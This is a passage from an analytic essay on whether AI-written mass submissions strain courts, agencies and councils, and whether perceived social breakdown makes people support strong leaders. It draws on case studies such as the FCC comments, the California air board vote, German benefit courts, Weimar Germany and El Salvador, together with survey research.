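The night-shift nurse can write to the council herself instead of waiting for a reporter to call. Courts, agencies and legislators' offices also take in messages from the public. They set up their staffing and procedures when writing a message took real effort, and AI removes most of that effort. Step 3 of the argument holds only if the drop in effort, or something else agents do, makes public bodies fail.

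### Two ways to fail

Step 3 covers both a loss of capacity, when a public body stops doing its job, and a loss of legitimacy, when people stop accepting its right to do it. Either can happen without the other: a benefits court may have respected judges but take six years to hear an appeal, and half the country may reject an electoral commission's results even though it counted every vote correctly.

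Each kind of failure can lead to the other. People who wait years for a hearing may decide that the court is useless, and a commission that nobody believes may struggle to get money and staff. But slow courts are common, and most people who complain about them still obey their rulings, so a backlog is weak evidence of lost legitimacy. For step 3, a body must neglect its duties in a large share of cases, or a large part of the public must stop accepting it. Either failure must last for years, without another body taking over the work.

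### What a letter used to show

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop, with one stage at which institutions process the public's demands. The effort of writing an appeal or a comment protects this stage, because it keeps submissions few enough for staff to read. This protection was weak even before AI. After the 2020 presidential election, activists sent so many public records requests to election offices, including the one in Maricopa County, Arizona, that staff had to leave their election work to look for documents.

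Easily produced text can swamp officials with messages and mislead them about what those messages mean. If officials use software to sort the messages, a citizen may never learn why hers had no effect.

A letter to an official shows how much the sender cares because it takes effort to write. When AI does the writing, officials can misjudge how much people care, even if every message is honest. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, says that public engagement relies on this effort. If AI reduces it to zero, he asks, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

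Suppose 10,000 adults live near the hospital that the council may close. Of these, 500 (5%) care intensely about the closure and the rest have only a mild opinion. A good letter takes an evening to write, so only those 500 write one, and the council can be sure that every letter comes from someone who cares intensely. Then everyone gets an agent that writes and sends a letter in seconds. The council now receives 10,000 letters, and each has a 5% chance of coming from someone who cares intensely.

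The signal loses most of its value long before everyone has an agent. If a share m of the people with mild opinions write, the chance that a letter comes from someone who cares intensely is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95m)

When one in ten of them writes, the figure already falls to about 34%. Checking identities wouldn't help, because every letter comes from a real resident.

The council also benefits, because 10,000 letters give it a complete survey of local opinion, which it never had before. Suppose the 500 can't reach any other hospital, while the other 9,500 slightly prefer the larger one. Previously, the council would have heard only from opponents and might have thought the whole region was against the closure. With all 10,000 letters, it would see 95% support and might overlook a disaster for 500 people. It needs to know both how many people hold a view and how much it matters to them.

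The effort of writing a comment was never a very good measure of how much someone cared. Giving up an evening to write one is harder for a nurse who works nights, or for someone who writes slowly, than for a retired lawyer. Campaigns also reduced the effort by giving supporters a form letter to sign. Officials could recognize form letters and discount them, but they no longer can when a language model words each copy differently.

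### Comments in other people's names

People could fake public comments in bulk without language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down particular websites. It received about 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favor of repeal, many in the names of real people who had never agreed. One college student used simple software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

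The commission repealed the rules by three votes to two. The fake comments probably didn't change the outcome, because the chairman had announced his plan before most of the comments arrived, and the agency said it weighed the arguments in comments, not their number. An agency that actually does this can ignore almost all of a flood of comments, since copies of an argument add nothing to the first. It still has to find the few new arguments among the copies, and people who commented sincerely learn that it gave no weight to how many of them there were.

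A board with elected members has more reason to care how many people object. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, considered rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda get fewer than ten comments, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules before the vote. The board rejected them seven to five.

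Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, which a public affairs consultant had hired. CiviClick advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns, but the headline overstates the evidence. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the company's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. The company says it contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about 4% of them agreeing to send a message would account for all 20,000 emails.

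There are also good reasons to suspect that some of the emails were sent without permission. Several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies, two from people who had sent their messages and three from people who knew nothing about them. Those five weren't a random sample, since the other 167 people didn't answer. Even if they had been, the share of all the emails sent without permission could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

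It is just as hard to tell whether the emails changed the vote. People inside the agency told reporters that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and the consultant credited CiviClick with "turning the tide", though he was promoting the campaign in a sponsored article. But the rules might have failed without the emails. A federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the board's meeting in person or online, and many of those who opposed the rules were worried about the cost. The consultant also says that almost 40 local governments objected.

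When an office normally gets five letters, a campaign can look like widespread local opposition with far fewer than 20,000 emails. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) describes a similar dispute around San Francisco, where regulators were about to enforce a rule phasing out gas water heaters. A software company that uses AI sent them at least 85 emails that opposed the rule and looked like letters from concerned residents. A business association had paid the company, and the oil company Chevron gave the association about $150,000 during the quarter in which it campaigned against the rule. Regulatory staff then recommended a year's delay, though the order of events doesn't prove that the emails caused the recommendation.

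The operators of a go-kart track in Sydney feared losing their lease and appealed to their customers on social media. With help from AI, supporters made 3,682 submissions to the city council, almost all in favor of the track's application, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. The previous record for a development application was 800. The submissions probably came from real people. The operator boasted that the submissions came to 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read.

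The submissions average only about 94 words each. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, one person could get through them all in 24 hours of reading, or three working days. The 45 days make sense only if staff also have to record, summarize and assess each submission. The workload therefore depends heavily on what the rules require officials to do with each one. A council that may group 3,000 similar submissions together has much less work than one that must answer each of them.

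Legislators can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote their mail. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 32,000 emails on six political issues to about 7,200 American state legislators. They chose at random whether each legislator would get emails written by people or by GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's. Legislators answered about 17% of the emails written by people and 15% of those written by GPT-3, with no clear difference on three of the six issues.

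The experiment doesn't show that the emails affected anyone's vote, since a reply may be a standard paragraph from a legislator's assistant. It also didn't test what happens when a legislator receives thousands of them. But if AI's letters get almost as many replies as people's do, an office that wants to discount AI's letters will have to discount everyone's, unless it writes back to check who sent them. In North Carolina, Takemura reports, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the residents named in them hadn't sent them. A commissioner can do this for a dozen letters, but few offices have the staff to do it for 20,000.

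California has tried to solve the problem by law. The governor approved Cabaldon's bill on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Under the bill, an AI system isn't a "person" in public participation, so agencies could ignore comments from one. A California Assembly committee analysis proposed protecting people's right to use AI for their own comments. Distinguishing those comments from an AI system's own is sensible, but officials still have to work out which comments have a real person behind them. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that it created barriers to participation and did little about fraud.

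### When cases arrive faster than staff can close them

Officials can give comments little weight, but a court can't do that with an appeal. Suppose a court can close 110 cases a week and receives 100. If arrivals rise to 155, the backlog grows by 45 cases a week. After a year it reaches 2,340 cases, and a new case waits about 21 weeks before anyone looks at it. The wait keeps growing until arrivals fall or the court closes more cases.

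Trouble starts before arrivals pass 110, because cases don't come at an even rate. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time that a case spends in the office, in weeks, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The average case takes a tenth of a week, or half a working day, with 100 arrivals a week, and a full week with 109. A 9% rise in arrivals therefore makes it take ten times as long, and the staff may not notice anything unusual about the cases themselves.

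Longer cases can have the same effect as more cases. Suppose an office receives 100 appeals a week and can close 110. If AI-written appeals take 20% longer to read, it can close only about 92, and its backlog grows by about eight a week even though no more people are appealing.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs that agentic flooding is already happening. They define it as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a public service. They count ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents, so the term includes many cases in which a person types a prompt and pastes the output into a request.

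They had a language model search the web for services that might be affected, covering 13 areas of government in 12 countries, and it suggested 2,288. A service had to meet three conditions to stay on the list:

1. AI could plausibly make requests to it easier.
2. There was evidence of a matching change in demand.
3. Officials, or a reputable outside source, had publicly attributed the change to AI.

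The researchers found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, after one of them reviewed every case that the model recommended keeping or dropping. In 58 cases, government officials themselves blamed AI. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Some German courts that hear disputes over welfare benefits reported a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 and attributed most of it to AI. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

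In 87% of the cases, a language model wrote the text and a person did everything else. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents filing requests on their own. That is weak evidence that agents aren't doing so, because officials notice AI from the way a letter reads, and a short online form looks the same whether an agent or a person fills it in.

Most people involved acted in good faith. In a few cases, people committed fraud, such as using AI-made medical certificates to claim disability benefits in Brazil, or organized to overwhelm an office with records requests or voter registration challenges.

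The dataset can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues selected cases where somebody blamed AI, and an overstretched official may find AI a convenient explanation. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures for demand over time, and in some of these the rise began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They also think they missed many cases, since officials don't always announce why they are busy. The 84 cases therefore show only that complaints about AI are widespread.

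So far the strain has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues report overworked staff, requests for bigger budgets and calls to relax legal deadlines, but they consider this modest compared with earlier mass-comment campaigns. They think courts and tax offices are most exposed, because a successful claim is worth money and difficult paperwork used to keep people away. In legislatures, the strain has come from members and their staff. RadicalxChange reports that requests to the office that drafts bills for the US House of Representatives rose 72% in the first sixty days of the current Congress. The office's lawyers say that fixing AI-written drafts from staff takes longer than writing a bill from scratch.

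A surge can also mean that a service is finally reaching the people it exists for. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems such as potholes, reports rose by 33%, though the app didn't cause any of the problems. The same may be true of the German claims. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves a claimant's chance of success. But if the extra claims succeed about as often as earlier ones, many people who would once have accepted a wrongful refusal are now getting their benefits.

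AI agents that help people claim benefits could also strain government budgets. Some governments plan their spending on the assumption that many people won't claim benefits they're entitled to. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people claimed in the past. If agents help everyone claim, the government has to find more money or make the benefits less generous, even if it processes every form on time.

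### Fees, forms and who gets through

Governments had responded explicitly to the surge in just over half of the 84 cases. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools of their own, for example to sort comments or spot fake certificates. In 14 they made applying harder, and in 13 they made small changes to the service. Japanese officials blocked submissions from certain internet addresses to an energy consultation. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests.

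Adding friction means making people pay, appear in person or fill in a restrictive form. It usually works, and Schmitz and colleagues expect it to prevent a general breakdown, as it has in earlier surges. Fees are especially effective against fake crowds. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) describes an Irish office that decides appeals about access to environmental information and charges €50 for each one. Overwhelming it with 1,000 fake appeals would cost €50,000.

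The fee did not shorten the appeals. Officials complained that long AI-written documents were full of mistakes and irrelevant material, and that they risked missing the argument. The office now accepts appeals only by post or through a web form with a word limit. It made the change early. One official wrote that they hadn't seen many such appeals but had "no doubt they are coming", and the office says it has no evidence of automated appeals. Another official worried about people who have difficulty using the form. The office says people can still appeal by post and that it helps people with disabilities.

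That is a small loss in exchange for a shorter appeal, but a higher barrier can do more harm. The office in the earlier example would have to deter 45 of its 155 weekly applicants to keep up. Suppose 100 of the 155 would have applied without AI and the other 55 applied only because AI made it easy. If a fee deters both groups equally, about 29 of the original 100 and 16 of the newcomers will give up. The backlog stops growing and the office's figures look almost the same as before the surge, even though 29 people a week who used to get a hearing no longer do.

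A fee wouldn't affect everyone equally. Schmitz and colleagues point to research showing that friction mainly keeps out people who are poor, vulnerable or bad with computers. A company whose business is filing claims can treat the fee as an expense. Charging people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places, so welfare offices may need another barrier. Some barriers stop working as AI improves. For example, websites used to ask visitors to identify distorted letters or pictures to prove they were human, but AI can now do this.

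More staff, better forms and secure digital identity would protect access better, but governments take years to introduce them, and a surge can arrive in months. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect many governments to fall back on friction, such as fees and restrictions. They also cite research linking people's experience of public services to their trust in government. If the link is causal, a government that uses friction to preserve an office's capacity may lose some of its legitimacy.

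Using AI to read the requests would spare the public these barriers. The office would need to close about 41% more cases with the same staff, which seems achievable for routine work with current models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that any such system becomes a powerful filter. If it gives clumsy letters less weight than fluent ones, for example, it will quietly put people who write badly at a disadvantage. Citizens could respond by having their agents send more letters, each written to suit the filter, and everyone would then have to send more to be heard as well as before.

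### AI inside the institutions

Hartzog and Silbey make a much larger claim, that current AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions". Their article is about what happens when institutions use AI for their own work, which overloaded institutions have a strong reason to do. They say little about floods of letters from outside.

They use "institution" to mean the shared rules, roles and values of a whole field, such as law or journalism, which organizations like courts and newspapers put into practice. They argue that AI damages institutions in three ways. First, it erodes expertise, because people who hand their work to a machine lose practice and have less to pass on to newcomers. Second, it hides decisions that people ought to make openly. Third, it isolates people, who deal with each other less and stop feeling that they share a purpose.

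Hartzog and Silbey give the example of a taxpayer who learns that she owes $100,000. When she objects, the tax office tells her that its new AI system found the debt. The office can't explain how, but assumes that the system is thorough and unbiased. Even if the figure is correct, she can't challenge it, and nobody else can learn from her case what the rules require. A human official might also have refused to send the bill. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false and didn't report it as an attack. They argue that an organization that removes people from its decisions loses anyone who could reject a computer's output in this way.

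Backlog figures don't measure whether an office can explain its decisions. The overloaded office might use AI to draft all 155 decisions a week while its staff approve each draft in two minutes. It would be working faster than ever, but its staff might be unable to tell an applicant why she had lost.

Hartzog and Silbey cite a similar case in the Netherlands, where a government fraud-detection system falsely accused about 30,000 parents who had received benefits. Many had to repay sums they couldn't afford, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The case supports the claim that automated decisions can make a government lose its legitimacy. It also counts against the idea of a death sentence, because journalists and members of parliament exposed the failure and voters then chose a new parliament in an ordinary election. Officials and judges also did much of the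 damage by applying harsh rules strictly.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies that Hartzog and Silbey seem to be comparing AI with courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to work (from the abstract of his reply, in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). Real ones are often slow, expensive and closed to outsiders. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help, so she may be better off with the AI even if a good lawyer would help her more. The same goes for many of the people now flooding the German courts.

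Paul Horwitz, a law professor who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, thinks Perlman's question is a little beside the point. He values Hartzog and Silbey's article for its attention to the roles and habits that give institutions authority, which a count of costs and benefits can miss. But he adds that those roles and habits were already decaying, and describes AI as an accelerant poured on a house that is already on fire. If he is right, AI is responsible only for speeding up the decay, by an amount nobody has measured.

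Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions were fragile before AI. They consider the obvious remedy of using AI only where people remain accountable and can check its work, but reply that organizations under pressure to save time and money will weaken these safeguards. This is a reasonable prediction about some organizations, but they don't show that it holds for all of them, and they claim more generally that AI destroys institutions when people use it as its designers intended. Their argument also relies partly on limits that the best systems no longer have, such as rarely producing original ideas.

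The 84 cases suggest a more limited effect. In the great majority of those where governments adopted AI in response to a surge, the tool handled one step of the process, and laws in many countries restrict fully automated decisions. These are early cases, and governments that adopt technology slowly may still make the mistake Hartzog and Silbey describe, but later. But there is currently much better evidence that AI will make some offices harder to reach and some decisions harder to question than that it will destroy courts or agencies.

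Much of this strain has little to do with public debate. The German courts would have received more claims even if the country's newspapers and forums were working well. Such cases show that AI can burden institutions directly, but they aren't evidence for the claim in step 3 that institutions fail because deliberation has failed.

The Southern California vote is closer to what the argument describes, because the board was trying to find out what the public thought. The board was still able to hold its meeting, vote and send the rules back to a committee, which can propose them again. But the losing side now has less reason to accept the result. Environmental groups have asked prosecutors to investigate whether CiviClick and others committed fraud, and many of their supporters now suspect that they lost to people who don't exist. The district's five replies are too few to show whether they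 are right.

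## Whether people turn to strong leaders when society seems to break down

Step 4 of the argument is that people become more willing to support leaders who would override democratic rules when they perceive society as breaking down. A Californian who suspects that invented people helped defeat the clean-air rules might instead join another campaign, sue, or stop following local politics.

The claim is about perception, so it could hold in a country whose courts and agencies work well if enough people think they don't. It is also about more than wanting a strong leader, since a voter who wants a decisive prime minister may still be happy with parliament and the courts. Much of the research is hard to interpret because its questions don't distinguish such voters from those who want to get rid of both institutions.

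### Anomie in 28 countries

Anomie is the perception that a society's shared norms and leadership are breaking down. Psychologists borrowed the term from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, and they measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements about society and government. These cover questions such as whether people still have clear moral standards and whether the government is effective and legitimate.

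For *Our Country Needs a Strong Leader Right Now*, Sprong, Jetten and colleagues (2019) put 12 of these statements to 6,112 university students in 28 countries and asked whether their country needed a strong leader. The researchers mainly studied economic inequality, which they expected to make society seem broken and so make people want a strong leader.

Students who perceived more anomie wanted a strong leader more. The correlation was 0.23, so anomie accounted for about 5% of the variation in students' desire for a strong leader. With other factors held constant, each extra point of anomie on a 7-point scale was associated with a 0.19-point increase in that desire. Being one point further to the right politically was associated with almost as large an increase. If the link is causal and AI agents made society seem a full point more broken, which would be a large change, the students' desire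 for a strong leader would rise by only about a fifth of a point.

Students' wish for a strong leader averaged 5.25 out of 7, but the questions didn't mention democracy. In a 2017 survey of 515 Australians, Sprong and colleagues added four stronger statements, including one about a leader "who is willing to break the rules". The correlation between anomie and the wish for a strong leader was 0.33 after they controlled for age, income, education, gender and politics.

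They also ran two experiments in which people imagined joining the middle class of a country called Bimboola. In one version, the rich earned 50,000 coins a year and the poor 30,000. In the other, the rich earned 77,000 and the poor 3,000. People given the more unequal version perceived more anomie and wished more for a strong leader. The difference in that wish was large, at 0.8 standard deviations among 96 Australian students and 1.1 among 296 Americans. Among the Americans, it averaged 4.6 out of 7 in the more unequal version and 3.1 in the more equal one.

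But participants knew little about Bimboola beyond what its people earned and could afford, whereas real voters have a party and an opinion of the person seeking power. The experiments also varied inequality, not anomie, so participants may have wanted a strong leader to help the poor, whether or not they thought society was breaking down.

### Powerlessness and confusion

In *When Lack of Control Leads to Uncertainty*, Neerdaels, Teymoori and colleagues (2025) directly manipulated anomie, the perception that society is breaking down. They proposed that people who perceive this feel unable to influence politics, and that after enough failed attempts, politics stops making sense to them. A strong leader then appeals to them, on this account, by promising order and meaning.

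Researchers first looked at a representative survey of 1,504 Germans from 2006. The answers were consistent with the idea that anomie, the perception that society is breaking down, makes people feel powerless and uncertain, and that these feelings increase support for authoritarianism. According to Dolan (2025), in *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows*, this indirect link was small, and after accounting for it, the researchers found no significant direct link between anomie and support for authoritarianism.

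They then ran three experiments with a total of 846 Americans. In the first, some people read about a future United States with declining morals and ineffective leaders, while others read about a united, well-run country or about architecture. Those who read about decline felt less able to influence politics and supported authoritarianism more. In the second, people who imagined having no influence over the government became more uncertain about politics. In the third, people who read a text designed to make politics seem uncertain supported authoritarianism more.

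These experiments tested the links separately, so they don't show how much of the effect passes along the whole sequence. Effects shrink along a chain. If a rise of one standard deviation at each stage raised the next by 0.3 standard deviations, a rise of one standard deviation in anomie would increase authoritarian support by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations, by this route. Participants also answered soon after reading a text, and none of them had to vote for anyone.

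### Reformers, unifiers and governments in office

The kind of strong leader people support varies with what they think is breaking down in society. Crimston, Selvanathan and Jetten (2022), in *Moral Polarization Predicts Support for Authoritarian and Progressive Strong Leaders*, studied 1,664 people in Britain, Australia and the United States. Those who thought the main parties had very different moral values also perceived more anomie, or breakdown in society. People who thought the social fabric was breaking down were more likely to support authoritarian leaders, while those who thought leadership was breaking down were more likely to support progressive, democratic ones.

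*Study provides first evidence of a causal link between perceived moral division* (Dolan, 2022) describes a follow-up experiment in which 399 Americans watched a video about an imaginary country called Orinthia. When its two parties had opposing moral values, viewers perceived more anomie, or breakdown of society, and saw more need for a strong leader. Crimston gave Donald Trump as an example of an authoritarian strong leader and Bernie Sanders as an example of a progressive one.

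AI agents could cause both kinds of breakdown. Agents that pose as neighbors damage trust between citizens, which in this research favors an authoritarian leader. A court that can't keep up with AI-written appeals looks more like a failure of leadership, which might favor a reformer who promises to hire judges. It isn't clear which kind of breakdown matters more. Among the students Sprong and colleagues studied, a broken social fabric predicted the wish for a strong leader better than a broken government did, but the reverse was true among the Australians they studied.

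Wohl, Stefaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Strong leaders, not strongmen*, distinguished authoritarian leaders from unifying ones and beloved heroes. Around the 2024 American and 2025 Canadian elections, people who worried about polarization were more likely to support unifying leaders and heroes. People who were nostalgic for a more homogeneous society were more likely to support authoritarian leaders, but worry about polarization didn't predict that nostalgia. The samples were small, with fewer than 400 people in each study.

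Distrust may also work against a strongman, since he is one more politician asking for trust. Aarhus University's *When society feels like it is crumbling, people may want bold change* describes a similar tension in attitudes toward redistributing wealth. In American and British studies, anomie made people want drastic change, but distrust could keep them from supporting it.

*Sociopolitical consequences of COVID-19 in the Americas, Europe, and Asia* (Pizarro, Cakal and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 4,364 people in 17 countries during the pandemic. People who felt at greater risk, or who thought their country was politically unstable, were more likely to want stronger leadership and accept martial law. This was especially true of people who already favored authority and hierarchy. Egalitarian people were less willing to accept such measures, however great they thought the risk was. A crisis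 may therefore mobilize people who already lean authoritarian more than it makes others authoritarian.

Pizarro and colleagues also cite research showing that trust in institutions and leaders rose early in the pandemic. That would help whoever was in office, including a committed democrat. Economic crises seem to have a different effect. Funke and colleagues, whom they also cite, studied 827 elections in 20 developed countries since 1870 and found that the far right gained support after such crises. Real votes are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire, though people can vote for a far-right party without wanting it to abolish elections.

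### Disorder caused by AI

These studies examined inequality, moral division, general decline, disease and economic crisis. None tested whether disorder caused by AI makes people want a strong leader, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference.

The inference is reasonable for the sequence Neerdaels and colleagues describe. A nurse whose letter goes unread among thousands has lost influence, and a forum where she can't tell residents from agents is hard to make sense of. Harari similarly predicts that people overwhelmed by information will turn to a human they understand. But they may turn instead to a news source they trust, which may satisfy some of the same need for order. Readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* read the newspaper slightly more after taking a quiz about AI fakes.

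Researchers could test the link directly by randomly assigning people to spend several weeks on either a forum full of undisclosed AI agents or an ordinary one. They would then tell the first group about the agents and ask everyone whether a president should be able to ignore the courts. The question should name a specific act like this because people interpret "strong leader" in very different ways.

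### Polls on strong leaders

In a survey of 23,228 adults in 31 countries by the polling company Ipsos (2025), an average of 56% said that society was broken, and 47% said that their country needed "a strong leader willing to break the rules". The correlation between the two shares across countries is almost exactly zero, which suggests that a sense of breakdown is not the main reason people want such a leader. Germany had the highest share who called society broken (77%) and the lowest share who wanted a rule-breaking leader (24%). Singapore had the lowest share who called society broken (22%), yet 57% wanted such a leader.

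Support for a strong leader can fall even as more people think society is broken. Between 2016 and 2025, the share of French people who called society broken rose by 13 percentage points to 65%, while the share who wanted a rule-breaking leader fell by 38 points to 42%.

National averages can hide patterns among individuals. Germans who call society broken may still be the most likely to want a strongman, even if memories of dictatorship keep the national figure low. If so, the same disorder could be far more dangerous in one country than in another. German resistance to authoritarianism may also be weakening. Madata.GR's *Έρευνα στη Γερμανία καταγράφει ιστορικό χαμηλό στην αποδοχή της δημοκρατίας* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a German study from that year in which acceptance of democracy was at a record low and authoritarian ideas were gaining appeal.

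The share of people who seem to want autocracy depends heavily on what they are asked. In the Ipsos survey, 38% of Americans wanted a leader who would break the rules. In a later Ipsos poll, only 18% favored authoritarian government after reading a definition of it, according to EconoTimes' *Ipsos Poll Finds 18% of U.S. Adults Favor Authoritarian Rule* (2026). The definition included leaders with little accountability and no set limit on their time in office.

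Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* reports a 2023 survey of 24 countries. In the median country, 26% approved of a strong leader who could make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. The share had risen since 2017 in eight of the 22 countries with earlier figures and fallen in four. UNN's *One in five Europeans supports dictatorship under certain circumstances* reports that 26% of people surveyed in five European countries supported a leader who restricts democratic rights.

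People are more willing to accept authoritarian rule when the question offers them something in return. *Nearly half of Romanians would accept authoritarian regime that ensured order, stability* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that 46.3% of Romanians would accept an authoritarian regime if it brought more order and stability, while 47.2% preferred democracy even if it meant more conflict and political debate. Step 4 assumes that people make this trade, so the Romanian result supports it better than most polls do. But the poll asked people to assume that the regime would bring order and stability.

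Many people approve of both democracy and rule by an unchecked leader. *Supporting democracy while tolerating autocracy* (De Simone, Martini and colleagues, 2026) examined surveys from eight European countries between 1996 and 2022. On average, more than 90% of people approved of democracy, but more than one in five also approved of a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. There was no common downward trend in support for democracy across the countries. People with more education were consistently less favorable to a strong leader.

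In Italy, support for such a leader rose by 17.5 points over the period, to 33.2%. But in the Ipsos surveys, Italians' support for a leader who would break the rules fell by 26 points between 2016 and 2025. The questions and years differ, so the apparent trend in Italy depends on which data one uses.

Support for a strong leader can also result from having one. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) compares American surveys from 2021, 2023 and 2025. Only about 24% of Republicans approved of a strong leader who bends the rules in 2023, under President Biden, a smaller share than among Democrats. In 2025, with Trump in office, 58% of Republicans approved. They more likely had a particular leader in mind and approved of him, since a sudden collapse of American society can't easily explain a jump among one party's supporters.

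### Weimar Germany

The best-known example of a democracy giving way to a strong leader is Germany's Weimar Republic, which lasted from 1919 to 1933. It also produced an early version of the argument that failed deliberation justifies one-man rule, in the jurist Carl Schmitt's 1923 essay *The Crisis of Parliamentary Democracy*. Schmitt held that a parliament's authority rests on open discussion, in which members try to persuade each other and can be persuaded. He thought mass parties had made this discussion a pretense, because their leaders made decisions in closed committees and won voters over with propaganda. He also argued that democracy did not require a parliament, and that a dictatorship could be democratic if the people expressed their will by acclaiming a leader.

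Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933. His description of parliament was partly right and fits most modern parliaments, but that is no reason for a country to give up its parliament. Even if its members never change their minds, a parliament can still expose a minister's mistakes and elections can still remove a government, while a dictator acclaimed by the public offers neither protection.

German voters also showed little interest in a dictator for several years after Schmitt's essay. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, 18% in September 1930 and 37% in July 1932. Between 1928 and 1932, the Great Depression began and registered unemployment rose to about 6 million. These changes probably explain the Nazis' gains better than any decline in parliamentary debate does.

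Institutions were failing too. The last government with a majority in parliament broke up in March 1930 over how to pay for unemployment insurance. Chancellors then relied on President Hindenburg's emergency decrees. In 1932 he issued more than 60 of them, while parliament passed five laws. This order of events fits the claim that institutional failure leads people to a strong leader. But the Depression, which had helped break up the government in 1930, could have caused both.

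Some Germans wanted a strongman to end the chaos. Sprong and colleagues quote a teacher who had joined the Nazis and who recalled a monument in his home town with an inscription saying that the townspeople awaited "the man whose strong hand may restore order." The sociologist Theodore Abel collected such life stories from Nazi party members in the 1930s, so they show how converts explained themselves, not how most Germans responded to the same events.

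Other countries suffered badly in the Depression and remained democracies. In the United States, where about a quarter of workers were unemployed by 1933, voters chose Franklin Roosevelt, who greatly expanded the federal government's role but still faced competitive elections. He looks more like the progressive leader in Crimston and colleagues' research than the authoritarian one.

The political scientist Juan Linz explained such differences in *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978). He argued that a crisis alone doesn't bring down a democracy. A government that can't solve urgent problems loses support, and opponents who reject democracy gain it, but much then depends on the politicians in between. Linz called some of them semi-loyal, because they accept democracy but will tolerate or work with people who want to end it.

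Germany's last months as a democracy fit his account. The Nazis lost about two million votes between July and November 1932, and in November two-thirds of voters chose other parties. Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933 after conservative politicians persuaded him that they could control Hitler. Step 4 can help explain why the Nazis became the largest party, but they never won a majority in a free election.

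### El Salvador

In El Salvador, a majority of voters chose a strong leader and later re-elected him, knowing how he governed. In 2015 the country had more than 100 murders per 100,000 people, one of the highest rates in the world. Gangs controlled many neighborhoods and extorted the people who lived and worked there. The two parties that had governed in turn since the civil war ended in 1992 had not stopped the gangs, and both had been through major corruption scandals. Nayib Bukele ran against both parties in 2019 and won with 53% of the vote.

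In March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days. The government suspended several constitutional rights, and police and soldiers later arrested more than 80,000 people, many with little evidence against them. By 2024 the official murder rate had fallen to about 2 per 100,000. President Nayib Bukele won a second term that year with about 85% of the vote, although the constitution had long been understood to bar presidents from serving consecutive terms.

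Bukele's support in El Salvador is strong evidence that people will accept one-man rule from someone who ends a disorder they live with every day, but weaker evidence that disorder made them want such rule. His vote was much larger after the streets had become safe than when they were dangerous, so Salvadorans may have been rewarding him for the improvement. The earlier failure was also one of policing, and a collapse of public debate isn't needed to explain why people wanted the gangs gone.

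A leader who promised to end disorder caused by AI would find it harder to show success than one who promised to end gang crime. A shopkeeper knows when gang members stop coming for money, but she can't tell whether the accounts she reads online are now run by people. People would notice if the leader closed social media sites or made everyone post under their legal name, but many would dislike it.

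Salvadorans don't seem to think they have rejected democracy. Diario El Mundo's *Salvadoreños apoyan la democracia pero persiste indiferencia o preferencia por autoritarismo* (2026) reports that Latinobarómetro, a survey covering most of Latin America, now classes the country as a dictatorship or autocracy but still finds support for democracy among its people. Bukele is also popular in Uruguay, where 43% of people view him positively and 16% negatively, the best rating of any foreign leader there, according to la diaria's *Bukele es el líder internacional con mejor imagen en Uruguay* (2026). Uruguayans can admire his results without wanting his kind of government at home.

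Support for democracy across Latin America has fallen since 2010 but risen recently. Murayama's *Latinobarómetro* (2026) reports that 63% of people preferred democracy to any other form of government in 2010, compared with 52% in the latest survey. Infobae's *El apoyo a la democracia se recupera en América Latina* (2026) puts the figure at only 48–49% between 2018 and 2023. AS/COA's *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America* reports that support for strongmen has grown too, so Latin Americans, like Europeans, often want both democracy and strong leaders.

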